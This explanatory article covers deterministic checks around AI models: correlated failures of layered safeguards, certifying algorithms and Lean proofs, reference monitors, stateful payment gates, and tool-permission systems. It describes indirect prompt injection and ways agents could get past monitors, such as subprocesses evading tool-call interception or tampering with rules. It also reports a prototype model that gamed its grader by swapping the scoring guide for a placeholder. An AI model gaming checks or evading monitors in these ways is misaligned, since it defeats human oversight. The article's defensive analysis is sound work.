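# Deterministic checks around probabilistic AI components, and why layered safeguards fail together

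## What is a deterministic checker, and what are layers supposed to add?

A deterministic checker is a program that accepts or rejects an output or an action by fixed rules and always gives the same verdict on the same input. Examples include a compiler that rejects badly formed code and a bank's program that blocks transfers to accounts outside an approved list. Engineers put such programs around AI models because nobody can predict what a model will produce. They often add further safeguards, such as an input filter, a second model that judges the first, or a human reviewer. They hope that one safeguard will stop what another lets through. Whether this works depends on what a checker can establish about an untrusted component and on whether the safeguards fail on the same cases.

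### One component proposes, another decides

A language model produces text piece by piece, and at each step assigns a probability to every possible continuation. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (2026) distinguishes two ways of using those probabilities. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely continuation, while sampling draws from the distribution, so the same request can yield different plans on repeated runs. But some variation remains even with greedy decoding. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) reran identical prompts with greedy decoding and found that 6.3% of the responses changed. In those cases, two continuations were almost tied, and the arithmetic that broke the tie depended on which other prompts the computer was processing in the same batch. Such a model is a probabilistic component, meaning a part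 of a system that produces output from a distribution, where nobody can fix the output in advance.

The usual remedy is to let the model propose an output and have a separate program that can reject it. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which language models try to improve another model's written instructions. One model diagnoses failures, a second drafts a change, and a third grades the draft, but none of them can apply it. A coordinating agent applies the change only if the grader approves it and it passes a set of mechanical checks, which the grader cannot override. The agent then reruns the training cases and keeps the change only if the pass rate has not fallen.

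*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends using a fixed check wherever one exists and keeping model judges for qualities that no mechanical test captures, such as the clarity of documentation. It argues that a model tends to be lenient when grading its own work, and may score the same text differently on two runs when grading someone else's. A test suite returns pass or fail regardless of how persuasive the output sounds.

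The arrangement is attractive because checking an answer is often much easier than producing one. Finding the prime factors of a very large number can take an enormous amount of computation, while checking a proposed pair of factors takes one multiplication. Drawing up a school timetable is hard, but confirming that no teacher is in two rooms at once takes a single pass through it. The checker doesn't need to know how the answer was produced in either case.

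A deterministic checker needs a specification, a written statement of what counts as acceptable, and some requirements are hard to write down. For example, the text of a delete command does not show whether the user wanted the files deleted. *AgentTrust* (2026) reports on a software layer that screens the actions of AI agents, models that can run commands and use tools. Its fixed rules caught threats with a recognisable signature. On a collection made up mainly of attacks that had to be judged by intent, the rules' accuracy fell to 48.1%, while four language-model judges scored between 83.6% and 85.2%.

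### Deterministic does not mean correct

Determinism guarantees only that a program gives the same output for the same input, so a flawed program repeats its errors. Owners of Intel's Pentium processor learned this in 1994. The Los Angeles Times' *Does Your PC Have the Pentium Bug?* explained that the table the chip used for division lacked five entries. Dividing 4,195,835 by 3,145,727 gave about 1.33374 instead of about 1.33382. Critics cited in *The Pentium Problem* pointed out that the chip was wrong every time for such inputs.

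Intel estimated that an average spreadsheet user would encounter the Pentium flaw once in 27,000 years, while IBM said it could happen as often as once in 24 days. According to IBM Research (1994), Intel treated every possible pattern of 64 bits as equally likely, which put the chance of an error at one in 9 billion divisions. IBM simulated the calculations that people actually perform and arrived at one in 100 million. That explains a factor of 90 in the disagreement, and the rest came from the number of divisions, since Intel assumed 1,000 a day and IBM's figures imply about four million. The computer scientist Vaughan Pratt made a cleaner comparison by varying only the application. In Stanford University's *Error rate of Pentium bug varies widely with application*, he put the rate anywhere from one in 40 billion to one in a few thousand.

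The same holds for a checker. Call the set of all bad outputs B, and call M the part of B that the checker accepts. Once someone has written the rules, M is fixed. If the model produces an output in B with probability Q(B) and an output in M with probability Q(M), then the checker's miss rate, the share of bad outputs it lets through, is

Q(M) / Q(B).

All the randomness in the miss rate comes from the model, so replacing the model changes the rate even though the checker's code stays the same.

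Suppose an AI agent that pays a company's invoices proposes 100,000 payments, of which 1,000 are bad. A rule checker blocks any payment above a limit or to an account outside an approved list. It stops 900 of the bad payments, so its miss rate is 10%. The other 100 are for duplicate invoices from approved suppliers, all below the limit, and the checker would accept them every time the agent proposed them. The company then installs a new version of the agent, which makes fewer wild errors but pays more invoices twice. Now 400 of its 1,000 bad payments are duplicates, and the checker's miss rate rises to 40%.

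Shifts of that size occur in practice. Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, ran one set of 174 pattern-matching rules over three collections of agent actions. The rules missed 6.2% of the harmful actions in the first collection, 6.1% in the second and 52.9% in the third, which covered cloud identity, databases and other areas that the rules did not target. The two low figures are somewhat too favorable, because the rules' developers had tuned them on the first collection and patched gaps that the second exposed. (The 48.1% in *AgentTrust* comes from the third collection too, so the two results count as one piece of evidence.) Alotaibi and Ahmed found a starker contrast in a filter that blocks a prompt when a language model assigns its wording too low a probability. At one fixed threshold, the filter blocked all 100 harmful requests that had a precomputed attack string attached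 and none of 100 harmful prompts written in fluent sentences.

A checker can also meet its specification and still let harm through. In an early prototype of Wahi's system, a language model scored code from 1 to 5, and a second model rewrote the scoring instructions to bring the scores closer to those of human experts. The second model replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder. With nothing to grade against, the first model returned prose without any scores, and the surrounding program filled in a 3 for every quality. Those 3s were closer to the human average than the first model's earlier 4s and 5s, so the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The selection rule then chose the placeholder instructions, because it required a lower error but did not require the model to produce scores.

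Computer scientists call a checker sound if it accepts nothing that violates its specification. Soundness rules out flaws like the Pentium's, but it would not have helped Wahi, because the specification in that case left out what mattered.

### What a second layer adds

If one safeguard has a fixed blind spot, the natural response is to add another. Each safeguard is a layer in a stack, which is meant to allow harm only if every layer misses. This approach is called defence in depth, a term that comes from the military. OscarD (2025), in *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, gives several reasons for it, including that different threats may need different defences and that even a carefully examined barrier may have a hole nobody has found. The same post notes that layers can also fail together, as alarms, cameras and digital locks do when they share a power supply and it fails.

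Suppose the company in the example adds a second safeguard, a language model that reads each payment alongside its invoice and also misses 10% of bad payments. Two safeguards fail independently if knowing that one missed a case doesn't change the other's chance of missing it. If these two fail independently, the model misses 10 of the 100 bad payments that got past the rules, so 10 of the original 1,000 get through both. The joint miss rate, the share of bad cases that every layer misses, is then 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%.

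This is the product rule, and much of the appeal of layering rests on it. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) applies it to safeguards against unlawful acts by AI systems. If the safeguards fail independently, the chance that an act gets past all of them is the product of the chances that it gets past each one. Correlated failures make that reduction smaller. Yang calls this reasoning the multiplication argument. In Yang's example, a rule layer that misses 13.4% of harmful actions and a model judge that misses 10.5% would together miss about 1.4% if their failures were independent.

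The product also assumes that each layer can detect the kind of case in question. Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, illustrate this with openly invented rates. The model refuses 60% of malicious instructions typed by the user, an input classifier catches 70% and an output filter catches 50%, so 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.5, or 6%, get through. If the instruction is inside a document that the system retrieves later, the input classifier barely helps. The model alone lets 80% of these through, and the model and classifier together let 76% through. When the system retrieves a document that the user has no right to see, all three layers miss it every time, so 100% of these cases get through unless there is an access rule on the document itself.

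When failures are not independent, a correction term enters. Take the 1,000 bad payments and write down, for each safeguard, a 1 where it misses and a 0 where it catches. The average of each column is that safeguard's miss rate, p₁ or p₂. The share of payments with a 1 in both columns equals the product of the averages plus the covariance of the columns. Covariance is the correlation φ times the two standard deviations, and a column of ones and zeros with average p has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)). So, exactly:

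joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + φ·√(p₁(1 − p₁)·p₂(1 − p₂))

Alotaibi and Ahmed use the same identity and point out that the product rule is the case φ = 0. In the payment example, both miss rates are 0.1 and the square root is 0.09, so the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09φ.

| Miss correlation φ | Bad payments that pass both safeguards | Bad payments stopped only by the second |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 90 |
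| 0.1 | 19 | 81 |
| 0.4 | 46 | 54 |
| 1 | 100 | 0 |

A φ of 0.4 is close to the middle of what Yang measured between pairs of model judges, and positive values arise naturally if some cases are hard for every safeguard. At that value, 46 bad payments get through, more than four times as many as the product rule predicts. The second safeguard still helps, because 100 would have got through without it. Correlation shrinks the benefit of another layer, but removes it only when the new layer misses everything the old one missed.

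The relative error from wrongly assuming independence grows as the layers improve. If both layers have miss rate p, the true joint miss rate is 1 + φ(1 − p)/p times the product of their miss rates. At p = 0.1 and φ = 0.4, that factor is 4.6. With the same φ and a miss rate of 1%, it is about 41, so about 41 in 10,000 bad payments get through, while multiplying the miss rates gives only one. A designer who multiplies two small miss rates is therefore relying far more on φ being zero than on either rate.

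Two safeguards can also do better than independent ones. A negative φ means that each safeguard does better than usual on what the other misses, and in the payment example a φ of about −0.11 would mean that no errors get past both. The maximum φ is often below 1. Yang gives it for p₁ ≤ p₂ as √(p₁(1 − p₂)/(p₂(1 − p₁))). If one safeguard misses 5% and the other 20%, the maximum is about 0.46, where the worse safeguard misses every case that the better one misses. A φ of 0.4 between layers with unequal miss rates can therefore mean nearly total overlap.

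### Every layer also blocks good outputs

A bad payment must get past every layer, while any single layer can block a good one. Yang describes this as misses combining conjunctively and false alarms disjunctively. If two safeguards independently reject shares a and b of the good cases, together they reject 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b) of them. In a hypothetical model by Darapaneni and colleagues, an input and an output guardrail together block 4.9% of legitimate requests.

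Suppose each of the company's safeguards wrongly rejects 2% of the 99,000 good payments. One safeguard alone holds up 1,980 of them, and two with independent false rejections hold up about 3,920. The second safeguard therefore holds up about 1,940 more good payments, and it stops 90 more bad ones if misses are independent or 54 if φ is 0.4. That is about 22 good payments held up for each additional bad one stopped in the first case and 36 in the second. Unlike overlap in misses, overlap in false rejections helps, because if both safeguards rejected exactly the same good payments, the second would hold up no more of them.

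Alotaibi and Ahmed tested a stack of seven safeguards around one language model on 100 harmless prompts. With only one safeguard installed, the system refused between 8 and 39 prompts, depending on the safeguard. In total, 60 prompts were refused by at least one of these configurations, compared with an expected 81 if the refusals had been independent. Some of the overlap arose because the model refuses 8 of the prompts even without safeguards. With all seven safeguards installed, however, the system refused 83 prompts, including 23 that it had not refused with any single safeguard. Five of the seven safeguards had not measurably reduced successful attacks by fluent prompts.

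The extra refusals came from the safeguards interacting. One changes the model's standing instructions and another replaces the prompt with several altered copies, so the safeguards no longer receive the input they were tested on. Both formulas for combining layers assume that every layer checks the same unaltered case. The payment system would break that assumption if, say, its first safeguard cleaned up a payment's description before the second one checked it.

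## How can a checker guarantee an answer it did not produce?

The payment checker in the example misses some bad payments because its rules accept them. If a checker's rules reject every bad output, its guarantee holds whichever model produced the output.

### The guarantee and its proof

Let S be the set of outputs that meet the specification, and let A be the set of outputs that the checker accepts. Suppose two conditions hold:

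1. Every output in A is also in S.
2. The system releases an output only if the checker has accepted it.

Then no released output violates the specification. Every released output is in A by the second condition, and therefore in S by the first.

The proof doesn't depend on how the model produced the output, so the result holds for any distribution. It holds even if the model is badly trained, its maker replaces it overnight, or an attacker has tuned it to get past this checker. The number of attempts doesn't matter either, since rejected drafts do no harm as long as the one that passes is in S.

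The set M of accepted bad outputs is the part of A that lies outside S, and it is empty for a sound checker. If M is not empty, the chance that a given proposal is bad and still gets released is Q(M). A system that keeps asking until something passes runs that risk again with every new proposal. No ceiling on Q(M) below 100% holds for all models, because a model that always produces the same output from M has a Q(M) of 100%. Any lower ceiling has to come from knowledge of the model.

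In the invoice example, 100 of the first agent's 100,000 proposals were duplicate payments that the rules failed to catch, a risk of 0.1% per proposal. With the same rules, a hijacked agent that proposed only such duplicates would have a risk of 100%. Suppose the company gives the checker a ledger of paid invoice numbers and a rule that rejects any number in the ledger. The checker is then sound for the specification "never pay the same invoice number twice", and the risk is zero for both agents.

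Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that rejects everything never accepts a bad output. A useful checker must also accept a reasonable share of the good outputs, which is much harder when you can't tell from the answer alone whether it is right.

### Answers that carry their own evidence

One way is to require the program to return evidence with its answer. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010) surveys programs that do this. An ordinary program takes an input x and returns an output y, which the user must trust. A certifying algorithm also returns a witness w, and a separate checker accepts y only if w proves that y is correct for x.

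Their first example is two-coloring a graph, which is a set of points with lines joining some pairs. The task is to color every point red or blue so that no line joins two points of the same color. Seating guests at two tables so that no two who have quarreled sit together is the same problem. Suppose there are six guests and seven quarrels: Ana with Ben, Ben with Cleo, Cleo with Dan, Dan with Eva, Eva with Ana, and Finn with both Ana and Cleo. Can the host seat them this way?

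If a program answers only "no", the host has to try all 64 possible seatings to check the answer. A certifying program also gives a witness, in this case the ring of quarrels Ana–Ben–Cleo–Dan–Eva–Ana. If Ana sits at the first table, Ben must sit at the second, Cleo at the first, Dan at the second and Eva at the first, which puts Eva with Ana, with whom she has quarreled. Any ring with an odd number of quarrels leads to the same contradiction, so the checker needs to confirm only that the five quarrels are on the list, that they form a closed ring, and that five is odd.

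If Dan and Eva make up, the answer becomes "yes", and the witness is a seating with Ana and Cleo at one table and the other four at the second. The checker confirms that each of the six remaining quarrels is between people at different tables.

The program can find either witness with one procedure. It seats Ana at the first table and her enemies Ben, Eva and Finn at the second. It then seats Cleo at the first table because of Ben, and Dan at the first because of Eva, recording which guest forced each choice. If no two enemies share a table, the seating is the witness. In the original problem, Cleo and Dan are enemies at the same table, so the program traces both back to Ana. Each trail has two links, and the quarrel between Cleo and Dan adds a fifth, which completes the ring. The total is always odd because the trails of two guests at the same table are either both even or both odd in length,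 so together they have an even number of links, and the quarrel adds one.

As McConnell and colleagues point out, the host only has to understand why an odd ring rules out a seating, not that an odd ring exists whenever two tables fail. The second fact matters to the programmer, who wants a witness for every answer. If a faulty program returns the right answer with a broken witness, the checker will reject that correct answer, but it will never accept a wrong one.

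Noschinski, Rizkallah and Mehlhorn write the property that a witness test W must have as a formula:

for all x, y and w: φ(x) ∧ W(x, y, w) → ψ(x, y)

Here φ is a condition that the input must meet, and ψ is the specification. The formula is the first condition of the acceptance-set result, that A lies inside S, with the assumption about the input written out. For a route planner, φ might require that no road has a negative length. If the input does not meet φ, the guarantee does not hold.

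A test is sound if no wrong answer can pass it. Many quick tests catch a lot of errors without being sound. Casting out nines, an old check on multiplication, compares the digit sums of the factors with the digit sum of the product. It accepts 17 × 24 = 408, which is right, but also 17 × 24 = 480, because swapping two digits leaves their sum unchanged. If a clerk sometimes swaps digits, the check will miss that error every time. Now suppose a program claims that 6 is the greatest common divisor of 84 and 30, and supplies the equation 6 = 3 × 30 − 84 as a witness. The checker confirms that 6 divides both numbers and that the equation holds. Any number that divides both 84 and 30 must also divide 3 × 30 − 84, so no common divisor can exceed 6. The same reasoning applies to any answer that passes, so this test is sound.

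McConnell and colleagues count more than 100 certifying algorithms, including ones for shortest routes and maximum network flows. The checkers for these algorithms are often short enough to prove correct, even when proving the main program correct is infeasible. Rizkallah reports in *A Simpl Shortest Path Checker Verification* that she and her colleagues had proved the correctness of checkers from LEDA, a widely used library of algorithms. These researchers were concerned with bugs in conventional software, but the argument applies equally if a language model supplies the answer and the witness.

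### A general witness: the formal proof

Each certifying algorithm needs its own kind of witness and its own argument for why that witness suffices. Proof assistants instead use one kind of witness, the formal proof. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* describes it as an argument cut into steps so basic that a computer can verify each one mechanically. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone first states the theorem in the assistant's formal language. A person, a search program or a language model then writes a proof. A small program called the kernel accepts the proof only if each step follows by fixed rules from the axioms and earlier steps.

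For example, one can prove that the sum of two even numbers is even by writing them as 2m and 2n, adding them to get 2m + 2n, and rewriting the sum as 2(m + n). If a language model wrote 2mn in the last step, the kernel would reject the proof there, however fluent the accompanying commentary. The guarantee doesn't depend on the software or guesswork used to find the proof.

In August 2026, Anthropic's model Claude used Lean to write a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean*, many copies of Claude worked in parallel for about eleven days and produced about 13 million lines of code containing 29,511 theorems. Humans wrote one line of Lean, the statement of the theorem. The proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms and has no gaps, and Anthropic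 confirmed it with two independent checkers.

The copies made mistakes. On the third day, one of them pointed out that another's planned argument rested on a false claim. Copies also reviewed each other's intermediate statements before trying to prove them, and caught several false ones. Those reviews saved effort, but the final guarantee doesn't depend on them, because a false statement would have had no proof for the kernel to accept. In Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem*, the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who leads a separate effort to formalise the theorem, confirms that the proof assumes nothing beyond the axioms of mathematics.

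Formal proof therefore reduces what a person has to read. For Fermat's theorem, that is one line out of 13 million. For an earlier OpenAI release, noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that checking the translation into Lean means reading twelve statements instead of 249 pages. A person still has to read these statements because the kernel cannot check whether they express what their author meant. The reader should also check the list of axioms, since Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows a bogus proof that passed only because it relied on an extra axiom.

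The second condition of the result, that the system releases only what the checker accepted, is easy to break when a proof exists in two versions. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, and published both a paper and a Lean proof. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026) concludes that the Lean code is not a faithful translation of OpenAI's paper, which claims a stronger version of one estimate than the code proves. Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, who led the study, still thinks the code accurately reflects a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. The kernel checked only the code, so its guarantee does not extend to OpenAI's paper.

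### Checks of form

A kernel also examines only form, since it compares symbols with rules. Its verdict bears on truth because logicians have shown that the rules derive only true statements from true ones. An argument also connects the odd ring of quarrels to the conclusion drawn from it. Many of the checks that engineers place around language models have no such argument to support them.

The most common deterministic check uses a schema, which lists the fields an output must contain and the type of value each may hold. A schema for payments might require a supplier's name, an account number of a certain length and a positive amount. A program can compare a finished output with the schema and reject it if the two do not match. It can also enforce the schema while the model writes, which is called constrained decoding. Before the model adds each piece of text, the program works out which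 pieces could still lead to a valid output. It sets the probability of all others to zero and scales up the remaining probabilities so that they sum to one. If the model finishes within its length limit, the output has the required form.

The guarantee that an output fits the schema is as strong as the kernel's, and it is useful. A schema that required a score would have exposed the failure in Wahi's early prototype. But a payment of 9,400 for an invoice of 4,900 also fits the schema, and so does a payment to an account that doesn't exist, if the account number has the right length.

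Forcing a model's output to fit a schema can also hide its uncertainty. Suppose a model reviewing an invoice would write "unclear" with probability 0.7, "approve" with probability 0.2 and "reject" with probability 0.1, but the schema allows only "approve" and "reject". Once those two probabilities are rescaled to sum to 1, the model approves with probability 0.2/0.3, or about 67%, and rejects with probability of about 33%. The receiving program gets a well-formed decision with no sign that the model would usually have declined to give one. Adding "unclear" to the permitted values fixes this case, but only if the designer anticipates it.

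A company can go further and compare the amount with the one on the stored invoice. This tests whether the amount is correct, at least according to the company's own records. The test is possible because the records contain an independent copy of the right answer, and no such copy exists for most of what people ask language models to write.

### Where no cheap certificate exists

With three tables instead of two, a "no" becomes much harder to certify. A "yes" is still easy, because the checker can inspect the proposed seating. A "no" sometimes has a simple proof, such as four guests who all quarrel with one another. But suppose that Dan and Eva quarrel again, as in the original problem, and that Finn quarrels with everyone. The ring of five now needs three tables and Finn needs a fourth, even though no four guests all quarrel with one another. For larger parties, the reasons that no seating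 works can be far more complicated.

Nobody has found a type of short witness that covers every such failure. If one existed, the problem classes NP and co-NP would be the same, which most specialists doubt. The checker could try every seating itself, but there are about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ ways to seat 40 guests at three tables, and trying a billion per second would take nearly 400 years. Better methods are much faster on many lists of quarrels, but none is known to be fast on all of them. Hindustan Times reports that in October 2026 OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjectured limit on how fast algorithms can solve such problems. A disproof would allow faster searches but would not by itself supply short witnesses.

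A sound checker can therefore release "here is a seating" but must often withhold "no seating exists", even when the model is right. Accepting such claims without checking them would let bad outputs into A and void the guarantee.

McConnell and colleagues prove that any deterministic program can be turned into a certifying one, in a weak sense, without becoming substantially slower, but their construction requires a formal proof that the program is correct. No such proof exists for a language model, and if one did, there would be little need for the checker.

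Other outputs lack a certificate because nobody can write down their specification. There is no formal definition of a fair summary, or of medical advice that suits a particular patient, so a program has nothing to test a witness against. A designer can check parts of such an output, such as whether each quotation in a summary appears in the source, but the guarantee then covers only the quotations and not the fairness of the summary.

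### The price in withheld answers

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, written by an unreleased model and organised into 372 groups of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI announced Lean versions of "many of the proofs", with more to follow. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, put the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%, and noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Quanta Magazine puts the share at about a third.

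Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day of their release. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two depended on. A kernel stops this kind of mistake because a line with the wrong sign doesn't follow from the line before it. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, in some cases to repair proofs.

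Alex Townsend, a mathematician at Cornell University, thinks OpenAI should have announced the manuscripts with Lean proofs first, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). If the company had released only those manuscripts, and if the 42% figure applies to the 372 groups, it would have published about 156 groups and held back 216. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or fixable and some of the proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). If he is also right about the unformalised results, requiring Lean proofs would have held back more correct or fixable work than bad work.

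In the acceptance-set result, the withheld good answers are those in S but outside A. A better checker, or a model that supplies better witnesses, can shrink this set without weakening the guarantee. Mathematicians can also release the unverified results under a different label, as OpenAI did when it warned that results without a Lean proof might contain errors. Readers then get more results, but the guarantee covers only those that passed the kernel.

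For some answers, requiring a machine-checked proof only adds a delay. OpenAI said that its model took about 88 hours to solve the Navier–Stokes problem and another 17 to formalise and verify the solution, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*. In 2013, Harald Helfgott announced a proof that every odd number greater than 5 is the sum of three primes. It was not formally verified until November 2026, so a rule that admitted only machine-checked proofs would have excluded it for 13 years. Quanta Magazine, which reports this, also reports that such delays are shrinking quickly. Anthropic said that same month that a formalisation of Fermat's Last Theorem, which had taken eleven days in August, now takes 30 hours.

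## How can a checker limit what an agent or a machine does over time?

A proof kernel can examine a whole proof before anyone relies on it, but an agent's actions take effect one at a time. Some can't be undone, so a checker has to judge each action before it happens, without knowing what the agent will propose next. The verdict may also depend on earlier actions. A payment of 4,000 may be within a daily limit in the morning but exceed it in the afternoon, after other payments have gone through.

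### The reference monitor

Computer security has had a model for such a checker since 1972, when James Anderson described the reference monitor in a planning study for the US Air Force. The monitor permits or refuses each attempt by a program to access data or devices. Anderson required that the system invoke the monitor for every attempt, that nobody be able to tamper with it, and that it be small enough to analyse and test thoroughly.

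Engineers call the first requirement complete mediation. It is the second condition of the acceptance-set result, applied to actions instead of answers, and AI agents make it easy to break. Many safeguards intercept an agent's tool calls, which are structured requests for the surrounding program to do something, such as send an email or read a file. *ActPlane* (2026) points out that subprocesses and shell commands bypass this interception. If an agent writes a script and runs it, the safeguard checks the request to run the script but not the steps the script takes. ActPlane therefore enforces its rules inside the operating system, where they cover every process. One example rule blocks an agent from committing a code change unless the project's tests have passed.

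Tampering is also a practical worry, because agents increasingly maintain the instruction files meant to govern them. ActPlane lets agents write their own rules but aims to stop them from weakening rules set by a higher authority.

A language model is far too large and irregular for anyone to verify, so *NOMOS* (2026) sorts rival designs by how they rely on one. ShieldAgent extracts rules from policy documents but has a model reason over them while the agent works, and GuardAgent has a model write new checking code for each request. VeriGuard proves its policy code correct in advance but needs a model at each check to map the agent's data onto the policy's arguments. NOMOS itself translates a written policy into a gate and checks the gate before the agent starts.

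### A payment gate with a memory

The rule layer that Yang tested receives only the text of one action. A gate like that can cap each payment, but an agent could still send 50,000 in a hundred payments of 500. To enforce a daily total, the gate must keep a record of what the agent has already sent that day.

The simplest such gate is an automaton, a machine that holds a state and updates it by fixed rules. The state is s, the amount paid so far today. The company supplies a list of approved payees and a daily limit of 10,000. The gate resets s to 0 at midnight. When the agent proposes to pay an amount a, the gate checks that the payee is on the list and that s + a is at most 10,000. If both are true, it allows the payment and adds a to s. Otherwise it blocks the payment and leaves s unchanged.

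| Proposed payment | Total before | Verdict | Total after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 to Acme (approved) | 0 | allow | 4,000 |
| 5,000 to Birch (approved) | 4,000 | allow | 9,000 |
| 2,000 to Acme | 9,000 | block | 9,000 |
| 500 to Corvo (not approved) | 9,000 | block | 9,000 |
| 1,000 to Birch | 9,000 | allow | 10,000 |

The total starts each day at 0, and the gate blocks any payment that would take it above 10,000, so the total never exceeds the limit, whatever the agent proposes. Small details can break this guarantee. If the gate accepts negative amounts, a "payment" of −5,000 frees up room for another 5,000. If it checks two payments of 6,000 at the same moment, each against a total of 0, both pass. And if the agent can change the clock, it can reset the total at any time by starting a new day.

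Ray (2026), in *What Can Be Enforced?*, studies a version with a separate daily limit for each recipient, which needs one counter per recipient per day. The gate can have any number of counters, but each one only goes up, and the rules compare it only with fixed limits. Under these restrictions, a program can determine in advance whether a set of rules would ever block anything, which is a basic test for policy writers. Ray also proves that no program can determine this for every policy if the policy language has two counters that can go up and down and that rules can test for zero. Two such counters can simulate any computer program, so the problem becomes as hard as predicting whether an arbitrary program will halt.

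### What a monitor can and cannot enforce

In 2000, Fred Schneider showed that a monitor that can act only by stopping execution can enforce only safety properties. Informally, a safety property requires that nothing bad ever happens. More exactly, every run that violates the property reaches a point after which no continuation can repair the violation. The daily limit is a safety property because once 10,001 has left the account today, nothing that happens later can make the run acceptable.

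To see why, suppose a monitor enforces some property and never stops a run that satisfies it. If a run violates the property, the monitor has to stop it at some step, say the twelfth. Its decision can't depend on later steps, so it would also stop every other run that begins with the same twelve. None of those runs can satisfy the property, since the monitor never stops one that does. By the twelfth step, then, nothing that followed could have undone the violation, as the definition of a safety property requires.

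"Every invoice is eventually paid" fails this test because the company could always pay an unpaid invoice tomorrow, so a violation is never certain. With a 30-day deadline, a violation is certain once the deadline passes without payment, which makes the requirement a safety property. A gate on payments still can't enforce it, because the gate can refuse a payment but can't stop time from passing. Ray credits Basin and colleagues with separating the actions a monitor controls from those it can only observe.

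A monitor cannot enforce the rule "the secret does not influence the output" either, but for a different reason. Suppose an agent with access to a salary file posts the message "Budget approved". Whether the salaries influenced the message depends on what the agent would have posted if they had been different, and a monitor can observe only the run that took place. A company can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as forbidding the agent to post anything after it reads the salary file. This rule is a safety property, but it blocks harmless messages as well as leaks.

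A monitor can enforce more rules if it can edit the stream of actions as well as stop it. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker studied such monitors, called edit automata, in 2005. They can suppress actions and reinsert them later. Ray's example is the rule that every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation. An edit automaton can hold back each payment until the agent sends the confirmation and then release both, so no payment goes out without one.

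A gate that must decide before an irreversible payment can't enforce a rule that every payment is followed by a confirmation. If it allows the payment, the confirmation may never follow, and if it refuses, it might block an agent that would have confirmed. A monitor can instead hold the payment until the confirmation arrives, but only if the agent can continue without the payment's result. If the confirmation must include the bank's transaction number, the agent can't send it until the payment goes through, and the monitor won't release the payment until it receives the confirmation.

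Ray applies this to AI agents. A gate that decides before each action, blocks no compliant run and lets no violation through can enforce exactly those safety policies whose violations it can detect using its memory. Allowing the gate to replace a proposed action with another doesn't let it enforce any more policies, although it may let more useful work through. The theorem takes certain facts as given, such as whether an email contains personal data. If a fallible model supplies that fact, the guarantee holds only relative to the model's answer.

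Blocking an action also changes what the agent does next. Ray constructs two systems that behave identically without a gate and whose judges make errors at the same rates. After a block, one stops and the other proposes another violation, so no amount of data from ungated runs is enough to predict the losses the gate will cause.

The effect also appeared in tests. In 949 runs with and without a gate that relied on a small language model, the gate cut successful attacks from 45 to 4. It blocked 78% of the agent's calls, and task completion fell from 25.4% to 18.0%. In a separate set of 389 paired runs, 34 attacks succeeded only without the gate and 5 succeeded only with it.

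### Permission rules for an agent's tools

Many attacks on agents use indirect prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in an email, web page or document that the agent will read. One defence is to limit which tools the agent may call and with what arguments. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) does this with rules that allow or forbid a tool when its arguments meet stated conditions. It checks each proposed call against the forbidding rules first and then the allowing ones, and blocks any call that matches no rule.

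Setting permissions is difficult because each task needs different ones, and the agent may discover only halfway through what the task requires. Progent therefore has a language model write the first policy from the user's request and propose changes as the work proceeds. In an example from Shi and colleagues, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in a particular email. The first policy allows only a search for that email. The agent then finds that the list includes summarizing the user's recent emails and posting the summary to the user's account on the chat service Slack. The model proposes a second policy that also allows reading emails, looking up the Slack account and posting messages.

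Before a policy change takes effect, Progent uses a solver (a program that settles logical questions about formulas) to check whether the new policy would allow any call that the old one did not. The second policy would allow such a call, so it needs approval. After the agent looks up the user's Slack name, the model proposes allowing messages only to that name. This policy allows strictly fewer calls, so Progent applies it automatically.

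Suppose one of the recent emails contains a hidden instruction to forward the inbox to an outside address. The agent may obey and propose the call, but no rule allows sending email, so Progent blocks it. The instruction might also lead the model that writes the policies to propose a rule allowing the agent to send email. The solver would flag that rule as an expansion, and the approver could refuse it.

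A new policy takes effect without approval only if the current policy already allows every call that the new one allows. The set of allowed calls therefore cannot grow between approvals, even though a probabilistic component writes the policies.

Shi and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o on *AgentDojo* (2024), a collection of 97 realistic tasks and 629 security test cases. The share of attacks that succeeded fell from 39.9% to 1.0%. On a second benchmark, ASB, it fell from 70.3% to 3.9%, and most of the remaining failures involved attack tools whose names and descriptions closely resembled those of legitimate ones. The agent completed about as many tasks as it did without Progent. (AgentDojo understates what agents can do under attack, because, as *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) shows, the injected text sometimes overwrites information that the task needs, such as the details of a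 bill.)

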